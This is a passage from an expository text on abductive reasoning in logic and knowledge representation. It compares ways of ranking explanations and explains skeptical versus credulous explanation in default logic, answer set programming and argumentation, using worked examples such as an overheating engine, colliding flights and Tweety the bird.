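With priorities, we sort the hypotheses into classes $P_1, P_2, \ldots$, starting with those we are most reluctant to assume. The better explanation uses less of $P_1$. If two explanations are equal on $P_1$, we compare them on $P_2$, and so on. "Less" can mean either a proper subset or a smaller number. If the driver checked the oil last week, we might put "low oil" in $P_1$ and the other faults in $P_2$, and "rich mixture and low water" would be the preferred explanation. A single assumption from $P_1$ outweighs any number from the later classes, which is a drastic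 rule if the difference in plausibility is small.

Penalties allow finer gradations. Each hypothesis $h$ has a number $w(h)$, and the best explanation is the one with the smallest total. If all the numbers are equal and positive, this is the same as preferring the fewest hypotheses. A common choice is to derive the penalty from the probability of the fault:

$$w(h) = -\log_2 P(h)$$

Rarer faults have higher penalties, and halving a fault's probability adds one to its penalty. If the probability is 0.1 for a rich mixture, 0.02 for low oil and 0.05 for low water, the penalties are about 3.322, 5.644 and 4.322.

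| Explanation | Total penalty | Product of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Rich mixture, low water | 3.322 + 4.322 = 7.644 | 0.005 |
| Rich mixture, low oil | 3.322 + 5.644 = 8.966 | 0.002 |
| Rich mixture, low oil, low water | 13.288 | 0.0001 |

"Rich mixture and low water" has the lowest total penalty, about 7.64, compared with 8.97 for the pair with low oil. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the explanation with the smallest total penalty always has the largest product of probabilities. Here the products differ by a factor of 2.5. Among the preferred explanations, "low water" is now necessary and "low oil" is no longer relevant.

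The probabilities describe cars in general, but the ranking is the same for a car that is already overheating, like the mechanic's. Each explanation entails the symptoms, so the symptoms have probability 1 if the explanation is true. By Bayes' rule, an explanation's probability given the symptoms is therefore its original probability divided by the probability of the symptoms, and that divisor is the same for every explanation.

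However, the product is the probability of the combined faults only if the faults are independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely. Poor maintenance could easily make them dependent. Suppose that 6% of cars with a rich mixture are low on oil, while low water remains at 5%. The probability of "rich mixture and low oil" is then $0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.006$, which exceeds the 0.005 for "rich mixture and low water", and the ranking reverses. The engine theory itself also violates independence by ruling out a mixture that is both rich and lean, but this doesn't affect the ranking because no explanation contains both.

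### Arbitrary choices of individuals

Suppose Tom and Dan can prove they had nothing to do with the breach at the warehouse. Mary's explanation then makes the fewest assumptions, three, but a great many others also make three. For example, we can pick a name that does not appear in the program, such as Zoe, and assume that Zoe is a visitor, that the head of IT approved an account for her and that she made an unauthorised access. There is one such explanation for every name not in the program, and an investigator has no reason to start with Zoe.

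Caroprese and colleagues propose penalising such choices. Their test replaces a name in the explanation with a brand-new one, in some or all of the places where it occurs. If the result still explains the query, the original name was arbitrary in those places. The degree of arbitrariness is the largest number of successful replacements that share no places. Zoe's explanation has degree 1, since any other new name would do. Mary's has degree 0, because the program does not list a new person as staff. They call explanations of degree 0 constrained, and prove that these mention only individuals who appear in the knowledge base or the query.

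One could instead merge all the explanations like the one involving Zoe into "some visitor with an approved account did it". Caroprese and colleagues object that this is not specific enough, although an investigator could use it to decide which records to pull.

They also give a case where their criterion is doubtful. Suppose parents are ancestors, parents of ancestors are ancestors, and we learn that Ada is an ancestor of Ben. "Ada is Ben's parent" has degree 0. "Ada is the parent of Cy, and Cy is the parent of Ben" has degree 1, because any name could replace Cy, and each further generation adds one to the degree. The criterion therefore always ranks parenthood first, though most of a person's ancestors are not their parents. Choosing the explanation with the fewest hypotheses gives the same result. The degree also doesn't help in the car engine example, because the atoms there mention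 no individuals.

### Hypotheses about things not yet in the data

In some cases, the best explanation has to introduce a new individual. Koopmann (2021), in *Signature-Based Abduction with Fresh Individuals and Complex Concepts for Description Logics*, gives an example from geology. Holes have appeared in a street near a canal, and the query is that the ground under the street is unstable. The ontology includes two rules about evaporite, a rock that dissolves in water:

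- An evaporite formation that borders a waterway without a waterproof lining is affected by dissolution.
- Everything above an evaporite formation affected by dissolution is unstable.

The data include the street and the canal but no evaporite. Koopmann hypothesizes that an evaporite formation $e$ lies below the street and borders the canal, and that the canal has no lining. The formation is a new individual. "Has no lining" is a complex concept, a description built from simpler names, and a hypothesis limited to plain class names could not express it. The signature omits "affected by" and "dissolution", because an explanation in those terms would be too shallow. It also omits "waterway", since the data already list the waterways in the area.

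This hypothesis specifies where the formation is, so geologists can check it by examining the ground below the street and the lining of the canal. It would still be arbitrary by the measure of Caroprese and colleagues, since any new name could replace $e$. A penalty on new names suits a search for a culprit among known people better than a search for an undiscovered object.

Once new individuals are allowed, there are infinitely many possible hypotheses, and even the smallest explanation can be very large. Koopmann constructs a knowledge base whose rules work like a binary counter with $n$ digits. The query follows only if the hypothesis adds a chain of $2^n$ individuals, which is more than a million for twenty digits. In richer logics, explanations with complex concepts can be far larger. When the logic can express that something has at most one successor of a given kind, there is no general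 bound on the size, even for hypotheses without complex concepts.

### One hypothesis that covers the rest

Under semantic minimality, an explanation is preferred if no other explanation is strictly weaker. *Why not?* (Haak, Koopmann and Mahmood, 2025) defines an explanation $S$ as semantically minimal if there is no explanation $S'$ such that $K \cup S \models S'$ but $K \cup S' \not\models S$.

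Levesque rejected the weakest explanation because it is always the query itself. This objection doesn't apply with a hypothesis set, because the query is not available as a hypothesis. If we allow "or" in hypotheses about the engine, the weakest explanation in terms of the four faults is "the mixture is rich, and the oil or the water is low". It follows from each of the three explanations we found earlier.

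Koopmann and colleagues look for the weakest hypothesis, which every other hypothesis in the signature entails. In the Ebola example, "patient 2 had contact with an Ebola bat, or patient 1 infected patient 2" is not weak enough, because patient 2 could have caught the disease from a third person, who caught it from a fourth, and so on. The full answer refers to itself: patient 2 had contact with an Ebola bat, or was infected by patient 1, or was infected by someone else of whom one of these three things is true. Ordinary description logics cannot express this, so Koopmann and colleagues extend their hypothesis language.

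Their program computes the answer by adding the negation of the query to the knowledge base, deriving what follows in the permitted vocabulary, and negating the result. In the engine example, if the two symptoms do not both occur, then the engine has neither a rich mixture with low oil nor a rich mixture with low water. Negating this gives "rich mixture and low oil, or rich mixture and low water", the same weakest explanation as before.

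*ABox Abduction via Forgetting in ALC (Long Version)* (2018) describes an earlier method based on LETHE, a program that removes chosen names from an ontology while preserving what follows about the others. The method could exclude class names from the hypotheses but not relation names. Without additional steps, its hypotheses could be inconsistent, and on large ontologies most were likely to be redundant. Koopmann and colleagues' method accepts any signature and makes only inferences connected to the query. They found that on a collection of realistic ontologies, the solutions usually consisted of a few small hypotheses, so the very large explanations that are possible in theory seem to be uncommon in practice.

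### Connections through unrelated classes

The missing piece can also be a general rule. Haifani, Koopmann and colleagues (2022), in *Connection-minimal Abduction in EL via Translation to FOL*, describe a small ontology about academia that ought to entail "every professor is a researcher" but doesn't. It contains these rules:

- Anyone employed in a research position who has a qualifying diploma is a researcher.
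- Anyone who writes a research paper is a researcher.
- Every doctor has a PhD.
- A professor is a doctor employed at a university chair.
- Every funds provider writes grant applications.

One explanation is that a chair is a research position and a PhD is a diploma. Another is that every professor is a funds provider and every grant application is a research paper. Both are subset-minimal and contain two rules, and neither entails the other, so the usual criteria don't favor either. But the second links professors to researchers through an otherwise unrelated class.

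A more absurd example from Haifani and colleagues shows the problem with detours. An ontology entails that lions are felids, that houses are buildings and that mammals are animals. To explain why lions are animals, we could add that felids are mammals. We could instead add that felids are houses and that buildings are mammals, and nearly any other rule in the ontology could replace the one about houses.

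Connection-minimality excludes such detours. For the query "every $C_1$ is a $C_2$", it requires two descriptions $D_1$ and $D_2$ such that the ontology already entails "every $C_1$ is a $D_1$" and "every $D_2$ is a $C_2$". $D_2$ may contain nothing superfluous, and the hypothesis consists only of the missing links from parts of $D_1$ to the matching parts of $D_2$. For professors, $D_1$ is "employed at a chair and qualified by a PhD", and $D_2$ is "employed in a research position and qualified by a diploma". The hypothesis therefore links chair to research position and PhD to diploma. The explanation through funds providers is not connection-minimal because it needs two separate jumps.

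The criterion still needs a signature to restrict which names a hypothesis can use. If all names are allowed, "everyone who is both a professor and a doctor is a researcher" is also connection-minimal, but it only restates the query because all professors are doctors.

Haifani and colleagues built a program called CAPI and tested it on 387 biomedical ontologies, the largest with 46,429 rules. In one group of tests, they chose a statement that an ontology entailed, deleted just enough rules to break the entailment, and had CAPI look for hypotheses that would restore it. CAPI relies on a general theorem prover, which was limited to 30 seconds per problem.

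| Measure, over 1,805 problems | Result |
|---|---|
| Prover derived some clauses to work with | 92.9% |
| Prover finished its search in time | 57.0% |
| Hypotheses found | median 43, maximum 6,317 |
| Rules per hypothesis | average 1.00, maximum 2 |
| Class names per rule | median 5, maximum 49 |
| Prover's running time | median 0.6 seconds, average 13.6 |

The hypotheses are short, but there are too many of them. Someone repairing an ontology would typically still have to choose among 43, even after CAPI had discarded every detour it could recognise and every hypothesis with a superfluous rule. The tests put all of an ontology's class names in the signature, and a narrower signature would probably have left fewer hypotheses.

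### Has the chooser already chosen the answer?

In these examples, people seem to do most of the work before any program runs, when they choose which names an explanation may use. Koopmann and colleagues chose their three names because these names relate to known causes of Ebola, and the resulting explanations included those causes. In the geology example, Koopmann left out "dissolution" because it would have given a shallow answer. One objection is that choosing the hypothesis set already determines the answer.

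This overstates the chooser's role, because the knowledge base determines which explanations exist within the limits the chooser sets. For example, "lean mixture" was on the list of faults but appeared in no explanation of the two symptoms. When the chooser specifies a signature, they may not foresee even the form of the answer, as the chains of infection show.

The usual defence of a written list of hypotheses is that it at least makes the choice explicit. Levesque argued that logic alone cannot single out "hepatitis", so some selection has to come from elsewhere, and a written list is easier to criticise than a preference hidden in a program. Anyone who doubts the list can change it and run the program again, as we did with the four faults.

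I find this defence convincing for people who can see the list, but a driver who receives only the result is in a weaker position.

If "rich mixture" is missing, the program finds no explanation, which at least reveals a gap. If "low oil" is missing, it returns "rich mixture and low water" without indicating that another fault would have explained the overheating equally well.

"Rich mixture" is likewise necessary only because the theory and the list contain no other cause of high fuel consumption. If we add "fuel leak" to the list, and to the theory a rule that a leak raises consumption, then "fuel leak and low water" explains both symptoms, so the mixture may be fine.

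## How do skeptical and credulous entailment differ, and what does each make of an explanation?

So far, we have required an explanation to make the query true in every model of the enlarged knowledge base. Once rules have exceptions, a knowledge base can have several acceptable belief sets, and a query may belong to only some of them. Skeptical entailment requires the query to be in every set, while credulous entailment requires it to be in at least one. We can define explanation with either, and the results differ a good deal.

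### Default theories and their extensions

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic for beliefs that later observations may overturn. Its special rules, the defaults, have this form:

$$\frac{A : B}{C}$$

A default is a rule of the form "if we believe $A$, and $B$ is consistent with everything we believe, we conclude $C$." A default theory consists of a set $D$ of defaults and a set $W$ of ordinary formulas we regard as certain.

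*Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) illustrates this with a Professor J. In the default "professors normally teach", $A$ is "professor" and both $B$ and $C$ are "teaches". If we know only that J is a professor, we conclude that she teaches. If she also chairs her department, and $W$ contains the strict rule that chairs never teach, the default no longer applies and we conclude that she does not teach. But if "chairs normally do not teach" is instead a second default, the two defaults conflict, and the theory does not determine which one to apply.

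There is a circle here, because the defaults that apply depend on what we believe, and what we believe depends on the defaults that apply. Reiter's way out is to guess and check:

1. Guess a set $E$ of beliefs.
2. Discard every default whose $B$ contradicts $E$.
3. Treat each remaining default as a plain rule of inference, "from $A$, conclude $C$", and derive everything that follows from $W$.
4. If the result is exactly $E$, then $E$ is an extension.

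In symbols, let $\Gamma(E)$ be the smallest set of formulas that contains $W$, contains everything it entails, and contains $C$ whenever it contains $A$ and $E \not\models \neg B$. An extension is a set with $E = \Gamma(E)$. For Professor J with two defaults, there are four guesses to check:

| Guess, besides the known facts | Defaults left after step 2 | What we derive about teaching | Extension? |
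|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both | she does and she does not | no |
| she teaches | the one about professors | she teaches | yes |
| she does not teach | the one about chairs | she does not teach | yes |
| both | none | nothing | no |

The theory has two extensions. In one, J is a typical professor, and in the other she is a typical chair.

Some theories have no extension. Suppose a theory has a single default with no condition $A$, with "not $a$" as its $B$ and $a$ as its $C$. If we guess a set without $a$, the default applies and we derive $a$, so the result differs from the guess. If we guess a set with $a$, the default does not apply and we cannot derive $a$, so the result again differs from the guess.

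### Logic programs and their answer sets

Logic programs express exceptions with the word "not", which means that the program gives no grounds for believing the atom after it. Here is a program about a seminar:

$$a \qquad\quad b \leftarrow \text{not } c \qquad\quad c \leftarrow \text{not } b$$

The seminar is today ($a$). It is in the morning ($b$) unless there are grounds for thinking it is in the afternoon ($c$), and vice versa.

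Gelfond and Lifschitz use the same kind of test in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*. We guess a set $M$ of atoms. We delete each rule that contains "not $x$" for some $x$ in $M$, and then delete the "not" parts from the other rules. The remaining rules have no exceptions, so we can run them forward like the Horn rules of the car engine. If this produces exactly $M$, then $M$ is a stable model, now usually called an answer set.

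For the guess $\{a, b\}$, we delete the rule for $c$ because it contains "not $b$". We also drop "not $c$" from the rule for $b$, which turns that rule into a fact. Running the resulting program gives $\{a, b\}$, so the guess is an answer set. By symmetry, $\{a, c\}$ is also an answer set. The guess $\{a\}$ fails because both rules stay and produce $b$ and $c$.

Gelfond and Lifschitz read stable models as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold", but they meant their semantics only for programs with exactly one stable model. They set aside programs with several, such as this one, and programs with none, such as the single rule $p \leftarrow \text{not } p$. Programmers later used both kinds to solve puzzles, writing programs in which each stable model is a solution and having no stable model means that there is no solution. For example, the eight queens puzzle can be written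 as a program with 92 stable models, one for each way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

### In all belief sets, or in one

Vasileiou and colleagues define both kinds of entailment in a way that covers extensions, answer sets and ordinary models alike. Let $ACC(K)$ be the collection of belief sets that a logic assigns to the knowledge base $K$. Then:

- $K$ skeptically entails $q$, written $K \models^s q$, if $ACC(K) \neq \emptyset$ and $q \in B$ for every $B \in ACC(K)$.
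- $K$ credulously entails $q$, written $K \models^c q$, if $ACC(K) \neq \emptyset$ and $q \in B$ for some $B \in ACC(K)$.

The seminar program has the belief sets $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, c\}$. The query $a$ is in both, so it follows skeptically. The queries $b$ and $c$ are in one each, so they follow credulously but not skeptically. The query "$b$ and $c$" follows neither skeptically nor credulously, because no belief set contains both atoms. The query "$b$ or $c$" follows skeptically, though neither $b$ nor $c$ does on its own.

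So we cannot always combine credulous conclusions. We may conclude credulously that Professor J teaches, and also that she doesn't. Anyone who reports a credulous conclusion should say which belief set it comes from, and should not combine it with a conclusion from another set. We can combine skeptical conclusions because every belief set contains all of them. They also follow credulously, because the definition requires that at least one belief set exist.

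Without that requirement, a knowledge base with no belief sets would skeptically entail every query, since no belief set could be a counterexample. With it, such a knowledge base entails nothing, skeptically or credulously, which is the opposite of the convention in ordinary logic. Vasileiou and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they describe a knowledge base as consistent if it has a belief set "or, equivalently", if it does not skeptically entail a falsehood. By their definition, a knowledge base with no belief sets skeptically entails nothing, so it meets the second condition but not the first.

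Brewka and colleagues note that if the facts $W$ are inconsistent, the default theory has exactly one extension, which contains every formula. Every query then follows both skeptically and credulously. A definition of explanation therefore has to require a consistent belief set, because requiring only that a belief set exists would not rule out this case.

### Why credulous entailment is too weak in ordinary logic

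In ordinary logic, we can treat each model as a belief set containing the formulas true in it. For a consistent knowledge base, skeptical entailment is then the plain entailment of the earlier sections. Credulous entailment only requires the query to be true in at least one model, so it must be compatible with the knowledge base.

In ordinary logic, credulous entailment is far too weak for explanation. Even the empty hypothesis would explain the car engine query. If $q$ is true in some model of $K \cup S$, that model is also a model of $K$, so $q$ was already compatible with $K$. The empty hypothesis therefore explains any query that some hypothesis explains, and it is the only subset-minimal explanation.

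Extensions and answer sets avoid this problem because they contain only conclusions with some support. If we know only that J is a professor, "J does not teach" is consistent with that but is in no extension. No belief set contains it until we add another fact, such as that J is chair.

### Poole's link between explanations and extensions

The computer scientist David Poole showed that credulous reasoning with defaults and the search for explanations can be the same thing. Poole (1989), in *Explanation and Prediction*, keeps ordinary logic and the definition of an explanation that we already have, with a hypothesis set $H$. He calls any set of assumptions from $H$ that is consistent with the facts a scenario. To get an extension, we take a scenario to which no further assumption can be added without contradiction, and collect everything that it and the facts entail. Then:

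$$g \text{ has an explanation} \iff g \text{ is in some extension}$$

If $g$ has an explanation, we keep adding assumptions to it until we can add no more without contradiction. The result still entails $g$, because ordinary entailment is monotonic. Conversely, if $g$ is in an extension, a proof of $g$ uses only finitely many assumptions, and those assumptions are an explanation.

We can check this on the car engine, with its five formulas as the facts and the four faults as $H$. Only the two mixture faults exclude each other, so there are two largest scenarios. Both include low oil and low water, but one has a rich mixture and the other a lean one. The extension with the rich mixture contains both symptoms, so the driver's complaint has an explanation. The extension with the lean mixture contains only the overheating.

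"Overheating" is in both extensions, so it follows skeptically. As a prediction this would be absurd, because we would expect every car to have low oil, low water and an overheating engine. Poole avoids this by separating defaults from conjectures. Defaults typically hold, and we assume them unless something contradicts them. Conjectures, which include faults, possibly hold, and we assume them only to explain an observation. Defaults may also appear in explanations, since an observation can result from everything working normally.

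### How much should one predict from defaults?

Poole discusses what we should expect to be true when defaults conflict, using the example of Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Republicans are typically hawks, Quakers are typically doves, and nobody is both a hawk and a dove. Hawks typically support Star Wars, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Both hawks and doves are typically politically motivated, and Quakers are typically religious.

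Poole arranges the possible policies from the most cautious to the least. We could predict

1. only what follows from the facts,
2. what follows from the facts and those defaults against which there is no argument,
3. what is in every extension,
4. what is in at least one extension, or
5. whatever is consistent with the facts.

Each policy also allows everything allowed by the more cautious ones before it. Applied to Dick, they give:

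| Prediction about Dick | Most cautious policy that allows it |
|---|---|
| He is a Quaker. | 1 |
| He is religious. | 2 |
| He is a hawk or a dove. | 3 |
| He is politically motivated. | 3 |
| He is a hawk. | 4 |
| He supports Star Wars. | 4 |
| He is left-handed. | 5 |
| He is both a hawk and a dove. | none |

Skeptical entailment is policy 3 and credulous entailment is policy 4. Policy 5 is the weak compatibility that credulous entailment becomes in ordinary logic.

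Poole prefers policy 3 for prediction. He proves that there is more than one extension exactly when some statement and its negation both have explanations, so in every such case policy 4 leads us to predict both. Policy 2 avoids this but allows too few predictions. Suppose that Polly has feathers, is big and runs. By one default such an animal is an emu, by another it is an ostrich, and nothing is both. There is an argument against each default, so policy 2 gives us no prediction about what Polly is. Under policy 3 we predict that she is an emu or an ostrich, and in either case a bird.

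Poole also describes skeptical entailment in terms of explanations, proving that a statement is in every extension exactly when it has a set of explanations such that no scenario contradicts all of them. For "Dick is politically motivated", two explanations are enough, one based on his being a hawk and the other on his being a dove.

Not everyone would accept policy 3. If a default is a convention whose author has promised to list every exception, then having two extensions means the knowledge base contains a mistake. Somebody forgot to record whether Quaker Republicans are exceptions to the rule about Quakers or the rule about Republicans. On this reading, which Poole also discusses, the right response is to correct the knowledge base before predicting anything.

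### Two kinds of explanation

With several belief sets, the definition of an abductive explanation splits in two. Let $S$ be a hypothesis built from the hypothesis set.

- $S$ is a skeptical explanation of $q$ in $K$ if $K \cup S$ has a consistent belief set and every belief set of $K \cup S$ contains $q$.
- $S$ is a credulous explanation of $q$ in $K$ if at least one consistent belief set of $K \cup S$ contains $q$.

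Suppose we know that J is a professor and learn that she isn't teaching this term. Alongside the two defaults, the knowledge base contains the strict rule that nobody on leave teaches. The hypothesis set contains "J is chair" and "J is on leave". Adding "J is chair" produces two extensions, and she doesn't teach in one of them, so "J is chair" is only a credulous explanation. Adding "J is on leave" produces a single extension, in which she doesn't teach, so "J is on leave" is also a skeptical explanation.

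Adding a hypothesis can leave a program with no answer set even when the hypothesis contradicts nothing in it, which cannot happen in ordinary logic. For example, the program $p \leftarrow h, \text{not } p$ has one answer set, the empty set, but has none once we add $h$. If the definition did not require a belief set, $h$ would be a skeptical explanation of every query. Adding a fact can also give an answer set to a program that had none, whereas in ordinary logic no addition can make an inconsistent knowledge base consistent. The program $p \leftarrow \text{not } p$ has no answer set, but it gains one when we add the fact $p$.

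Some researchers use the same two words for a choice between explanations. In *Contextual Abductive Reasoning with Side-Effects*, Pereira, Dietz and Hölldobler (2014) say that a statement follows skeptically from an observation if it holds under every minimal explanation of the observation, and credulously if it holds under at least one. In this sense "rich mixture" follows skeptically from the driver's complaint and "low oil" follows credulously, although the car-engine theory uses ordinary logic. For hypotheses, following skeptically is much the same as being necessary, and following credulously is much the same as being relevant. The term "skeptical abduction" in a paper may refer to this sense or the earlier one.

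### Bill's skiing

Eiter, Gottlob and Leone (1995), in *Semantics and Complexity of Abduction from Default Theories*, examined both kinds of explanation for default theories. One of their examples is about the skiing habits of a man called Bill. We can describe them with two defaults:

$$\frac{\;: \neg\,\text{skiing}}{\neg\,\text{skiing}} \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{weekend} : \neg\,\text{snowing}}{\text{skiing}}$$

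Normally Bill is not out skiing. At weekends he is, as long as we have no reason to think it is snowing.

It is Saturday, so $W$ contains "weekend". The only extension contains "skiing". The guess that he isn't skiing fails because the weekend default requires only that "not snowing" be consistent with our beliefs. It is, so we would derive "skiing" and contradict the guess.

But Bill is at home. Such an observation would have no explanation in ordinary logic, but here "snowing" explains it. If we add "snowing", the weekend default no longer applies and the other default does. This leaves a single extension, which contains "not skiing", so "snowing" is both a skeptical and a credulous explanation.

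Surprising observations like this led Boutilier and Becher to replace addition with belief revision. Default logic handles this one by addition alone if the knowledge base records the conclusion as a default and the hypothesis set contains something that blocks that default.

### Flights from Rome and Milan

The two kinds of explanation separate in an example about air traffic, which also comes from Eiter and colleagues. In a simplified version, a plane from Milan takes off at 8.00 and flies by route 1 or route 2. The knowledge base does not settle which, so there are two belief sets. A plane from Rome takes off at 8.00 or 8.20 and flies by route 1, 2 or 3. The planes collide if they take off at the same time and use the same route, and when the rules do not produce a collision, we conclude that there is none. A hypothesis fixes a time and a route for the Rome plane, which makes six hypotheses:

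| Rome plane | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes off at 8.00** | collision in one belief set | collision in one belief set | no collision |
| **Takes off at 8.20** | no collision | no collision | no collision |

Suppose first that the planes have collided and investigators want to know how. "The Rome plane took off at 8.00 and used route 1" explains the collision credulously, because there is a belief set in which the Milan plane was also on route 1. The only other credulous explanation is the same hypothesis with route 2. There is no skeptical explanation, because no takeoff time and route for the Rome plane make a collision certain.

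Now suppose the flights are tomorrow and a dispatcher wants a schedule without a collision. The query is "no collision", and it should hold wherever the Milan plane goes. Four hypotheses are skeptical explanations, and they amount to two pieces of advice, either to take off at 8.20 or to use route 3.

A credulous plan would be useless to the dispatcher. "Take off at 8.00 on route 1" is a credulous explanation of "no collision", because the Milan plane may choose route 2, but it is also a credulous explanation of the collision.

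### Diagnose credulously, plan skeptically?

Eiter and colleagues conclude that credulous explanations suit diagnosis and skeptical ones suit planning. The reasoning is that after an accident we know the query is true, so we can ignore every belief set in which it is false and need only one that fits. Before a flight we don't know which belief set is right, so the plan has to work in all of them.

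A credulous diagnosis, however, leaves part of the explanation unstated. The Rome plane's time and route explain the collision only if the Milan plane was on the same route, and the hypothesis contains nothing about the Milan plane. If we add the Milan plane's route to the hypothesis set, then "the Rome plane took off at 8.00 and both planes used route 1" is a skeptical explanation. Here the two kinds differ in whether the choice between belief sets is explicit in the hypothesis, which matters to an investigator who has to assign responsibility to one crew.

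Making this choice tacitly can cause serious errors. Suppose a smoke alarm may or may not malfunction on a given night, and either a malfunction or a fire makes it sound. The hypothesis set contains only "fire". Without any hypothesis, there are two belief sets, one in which the alarm malfunctions and sounds and one in which it doesn't malfunction and stays silent. If the alarm then sounds, the empty hypothesis is already a credulous explanation, because the alarm sounds in one of the belief sets. A program that reports only subset-minimal credulous explanations will therefore return the empty hypothesis and omit fire. With skeptical explanation, "fire" is the only answer. Here it is better to diagnose skeptically, or to add the malfunction to the hypothesis set so that it is an explicit alternative to fire.

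Skeptical planning finds no plan when none is certain to work. Suppose the Rome plane carries a donor heart that will be useless if the plane leaves after 8.00, and a storm has closed route 3. Route 1 is safe in one belief set and route 2 in the other, so "the heart arrives and there is no collision" has no skeptical explanation. It would also have none if both routes led to certain disaster, so a dispatcher couldn't tell from the result that more information would help. A credulous search would list both routes as possibilities to check. The dispatcher could then phone Milan and ask which route the other plane is taking. The answer would rule out one belief set and leave a plan that works in the other.

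In some encodings, skeptical entailment is the wrong test for a plan, because it can reject a good one. Planning programs often turn a task into a formula of ordinary logic whose models are the courses of action that reach the goal. If a robot can reach a room by the left or the right corridor, "the robot takes the left corridor and arrives" is false in the models where it goes right, so it is not skeptically entailed. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore call a plan valid if the knowledge base credulously entails that the robot carries it out and reaches the goal. This test is safe in their setting because every action has a fixed outcome and the starting state is known. The belief sets here differ in what the planner chooses, whereas those in the flight example differ in what somebody else does.

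That difference seems a better guide than the distinction between diagnosis and planning. A plan should work in every belief set that reflects something outside the planner's control, but when the belief sets reflect the planner's own options, it needs to work in only one of them. Eiter and colleagues' advice gives the right result for the two flights because the dispatcher does not control the Milan plane.

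### Hypotheses that take something away

So far a hypothesis could only add formulas. With exceptions, removing a formula can also produce new conclusions, and some observations have no other explanation. Sakama and Inoue, in *An abductive framework for computing knowledge base updates*, give an example about two birds, Tweety and Opus. The program contains these rules and facts:

- A bird flies unless it is abnormal.
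- A bird with a broken wing is abnormal.
- Tweety and Opus are birds.
- Tweety has a broken wing.

Suppose we see Tweety fly. We can explain this by removing from the knowledge base the fact that Tweety has a broken wing, since the wing has presumably healed. Adding more facts about broken wings would not explain it.

Later we notice that Opus no longer flies. The program entails that Opus flies, so we now need to stop that conclusion from following. Adding "Opus has a broken wing" does this. Sakama and Inoue call such a change an anti-explanation, and they call the whole approach extended abduction.

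A hypothesis is now a pair $(E, F)$. $E$ contains abducibles that we add to the program $P$, and $F$ contains abducibles that we remove from it. The changed program $(P \setminus F) \cup E$ must be consistent, meaning that it has a consistent answer set. Sakama and Inoue then distinguish four cases, according to where the observation $G$ appears:

| | Skeptical | Credulous |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation of $G$** | $G$ is in every answer set | $G$ is in at least one answer set |
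| **Anti-explanation of $G$** | $G$ is in no answer set | $G$ is missing from at least one answer set |

Ordinary abduction is the special case in which $F$ is empty and we want $G$ to follow. If the $G$ to avoid is a contradiction, an anti-explanation is a set of changes that makes an inconsistent program consistent, similar to the repairs researchers use for contradictory data.

Mahmood and colleagues also let an explanation withdraw facts, but only to restore consistency after an addition. In extended abduction, a removal can explain something by itself. Only abducibles can be removed, so whoever sets up the problem decides in advance which parts of the program are open to doubt.

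These parts can include rules. In another of Sakama and Inoue's examples, the program contains the rules that all birds fly and all penguins are birds, and the facts that Polly is a bird and Tweety is a penguin. We then observe that Tweety does not fly. The abducibles are the rule that birds fly, which is in the program, and the rule that penguins do not fly, which is not. The minimal explanation, which changes as little as possible, removes "if Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" and adds "if Tweety is a penguin, Tweety does not fly". The rules for every other animal stay the same.

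Replacing the rule that birds fly with the rule that penguins do not would also explain the observation, but this explanation is not minimal, and we could no longer conclude that Polly flies. The minimal explanation preserves that conclusion, but we learn nothing from it about other penguins, so the program will again conclude that the next penguin flies.

### Testing whether a credulous explanation is skeptical

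A program that searches for an answer set containing the query finds credulous explanations. Sakama and Inoue prove a simple test for whether such an explanation is also skeptical. A constraint is a rule that rejects certain answer sets and adds no conclusions of its own. The constraint "not the query", which they write $\leftarrow G$, rejects every answer set that contains $G$. A credulous explanation $(E, F)$ is skeptical exactly when

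$$(P \setminus F) \cup E \cup \{\leftarrow G\} \ \text{ has no consistent answer set.}$$

If none is left, then every consistent answer set contained $G$. There was at least one to begin with, because the explanation was credulous.

Sakama and Inoue illustrate the test with a program written in letters, which we can read as statements about a shop. The program has a rule that if a customer paid, she paid by card or in cash, and another that she did not pay in cash if there are no grounds for thinking that the till was open. It also contains the fact that the till was open. We may add the abducible "the customer paid" and remove the abducible "the till was open". The observation to explain is that the customer paid by card.

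Adding "the customer paid" gives two answer sets, one with a card payment and one with cash. This is a credulous explanation of the card payment because at least one answer set contains it. It is not a skeptical explanation, because a constraint against card payments eliminates that answer set but leaves the one with cash. If we also remove the fact that the till was open, cash is impossible and the only answer set has a card payment. The constraint then leaves no answer sets, so the two changes together are a skeptical explanation.

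Like the test for ordinary entailment, this test adds the negation of the query, but with defaults we must add it as a constraint and not as a fact. For example, given the default that professors teach, "J is a professor" skeptically entails that she teaches. If we add the fact that she doesn't teach, we get a consistent extension in which she is an exception to the default, and we might wrongly infer that the original conclusion was not skeptical. A constraint cannot create such an exception, because it only filters the existing belief sets.

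### Arguments instead of rules

*Abduction and Dialogical Proof in Argumentation and Logic Programming* (Booth, Gabbay and colleagues, 2014) applies extended abduction to argumentation theory. The knowledge base consists of arguments, some of which attack others. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The belief sets are the complete extensions. A complete extension contains exactly the arguments it defends, and none of them attacks another.

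The arguments "Polly is an emu" and "Polly is an ostrich" attack each other. Each alone is a complete extension, and so is the empty set, because it attacks nothing and therefore defends neither argument. Either argument supports "Polly is a bird", but the empty set does not, so that conclusion is not skeptically supported. Poole concluded skeptically from the same evidence that Polly is a bird. Skeptical conclusions therefore depend on which belief sets a logic admits, and a single set that does not support a conclusion is enough to block it.

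Booth and colleagues treat a hypothesis as a change to the network of arguments and attacks. Suppose we add the argument that Polly has three toes on each foot and ostriches have only two. The new argument attacks the ostrich argument and has no attackers. The only complete extension now contains the toe argument and the emu argument, so the change explains skeptically why we accept that Polly is an emu and therefore a bird.

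Booth and colleagues find such changes through a dialogue between two imaginary players. The opponent attacks the emu argument with the ostrich argument. The proponent may reply with any attack that exists under at least one permitted change, or deny an attack that is absent under at least one. Each reply narrows the set of possible changes. If the proponent answers with Polly's toes, the opponent has no further attack, and the remaining changes explain why the emu argument stands. In a skeptical dialogue, the proponent needs this other argument. In a credulous one, the emu argument may defend itself by attacking the ostrich argument back, so no change is necessary.

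## How does abduction find the root cause of a fault?

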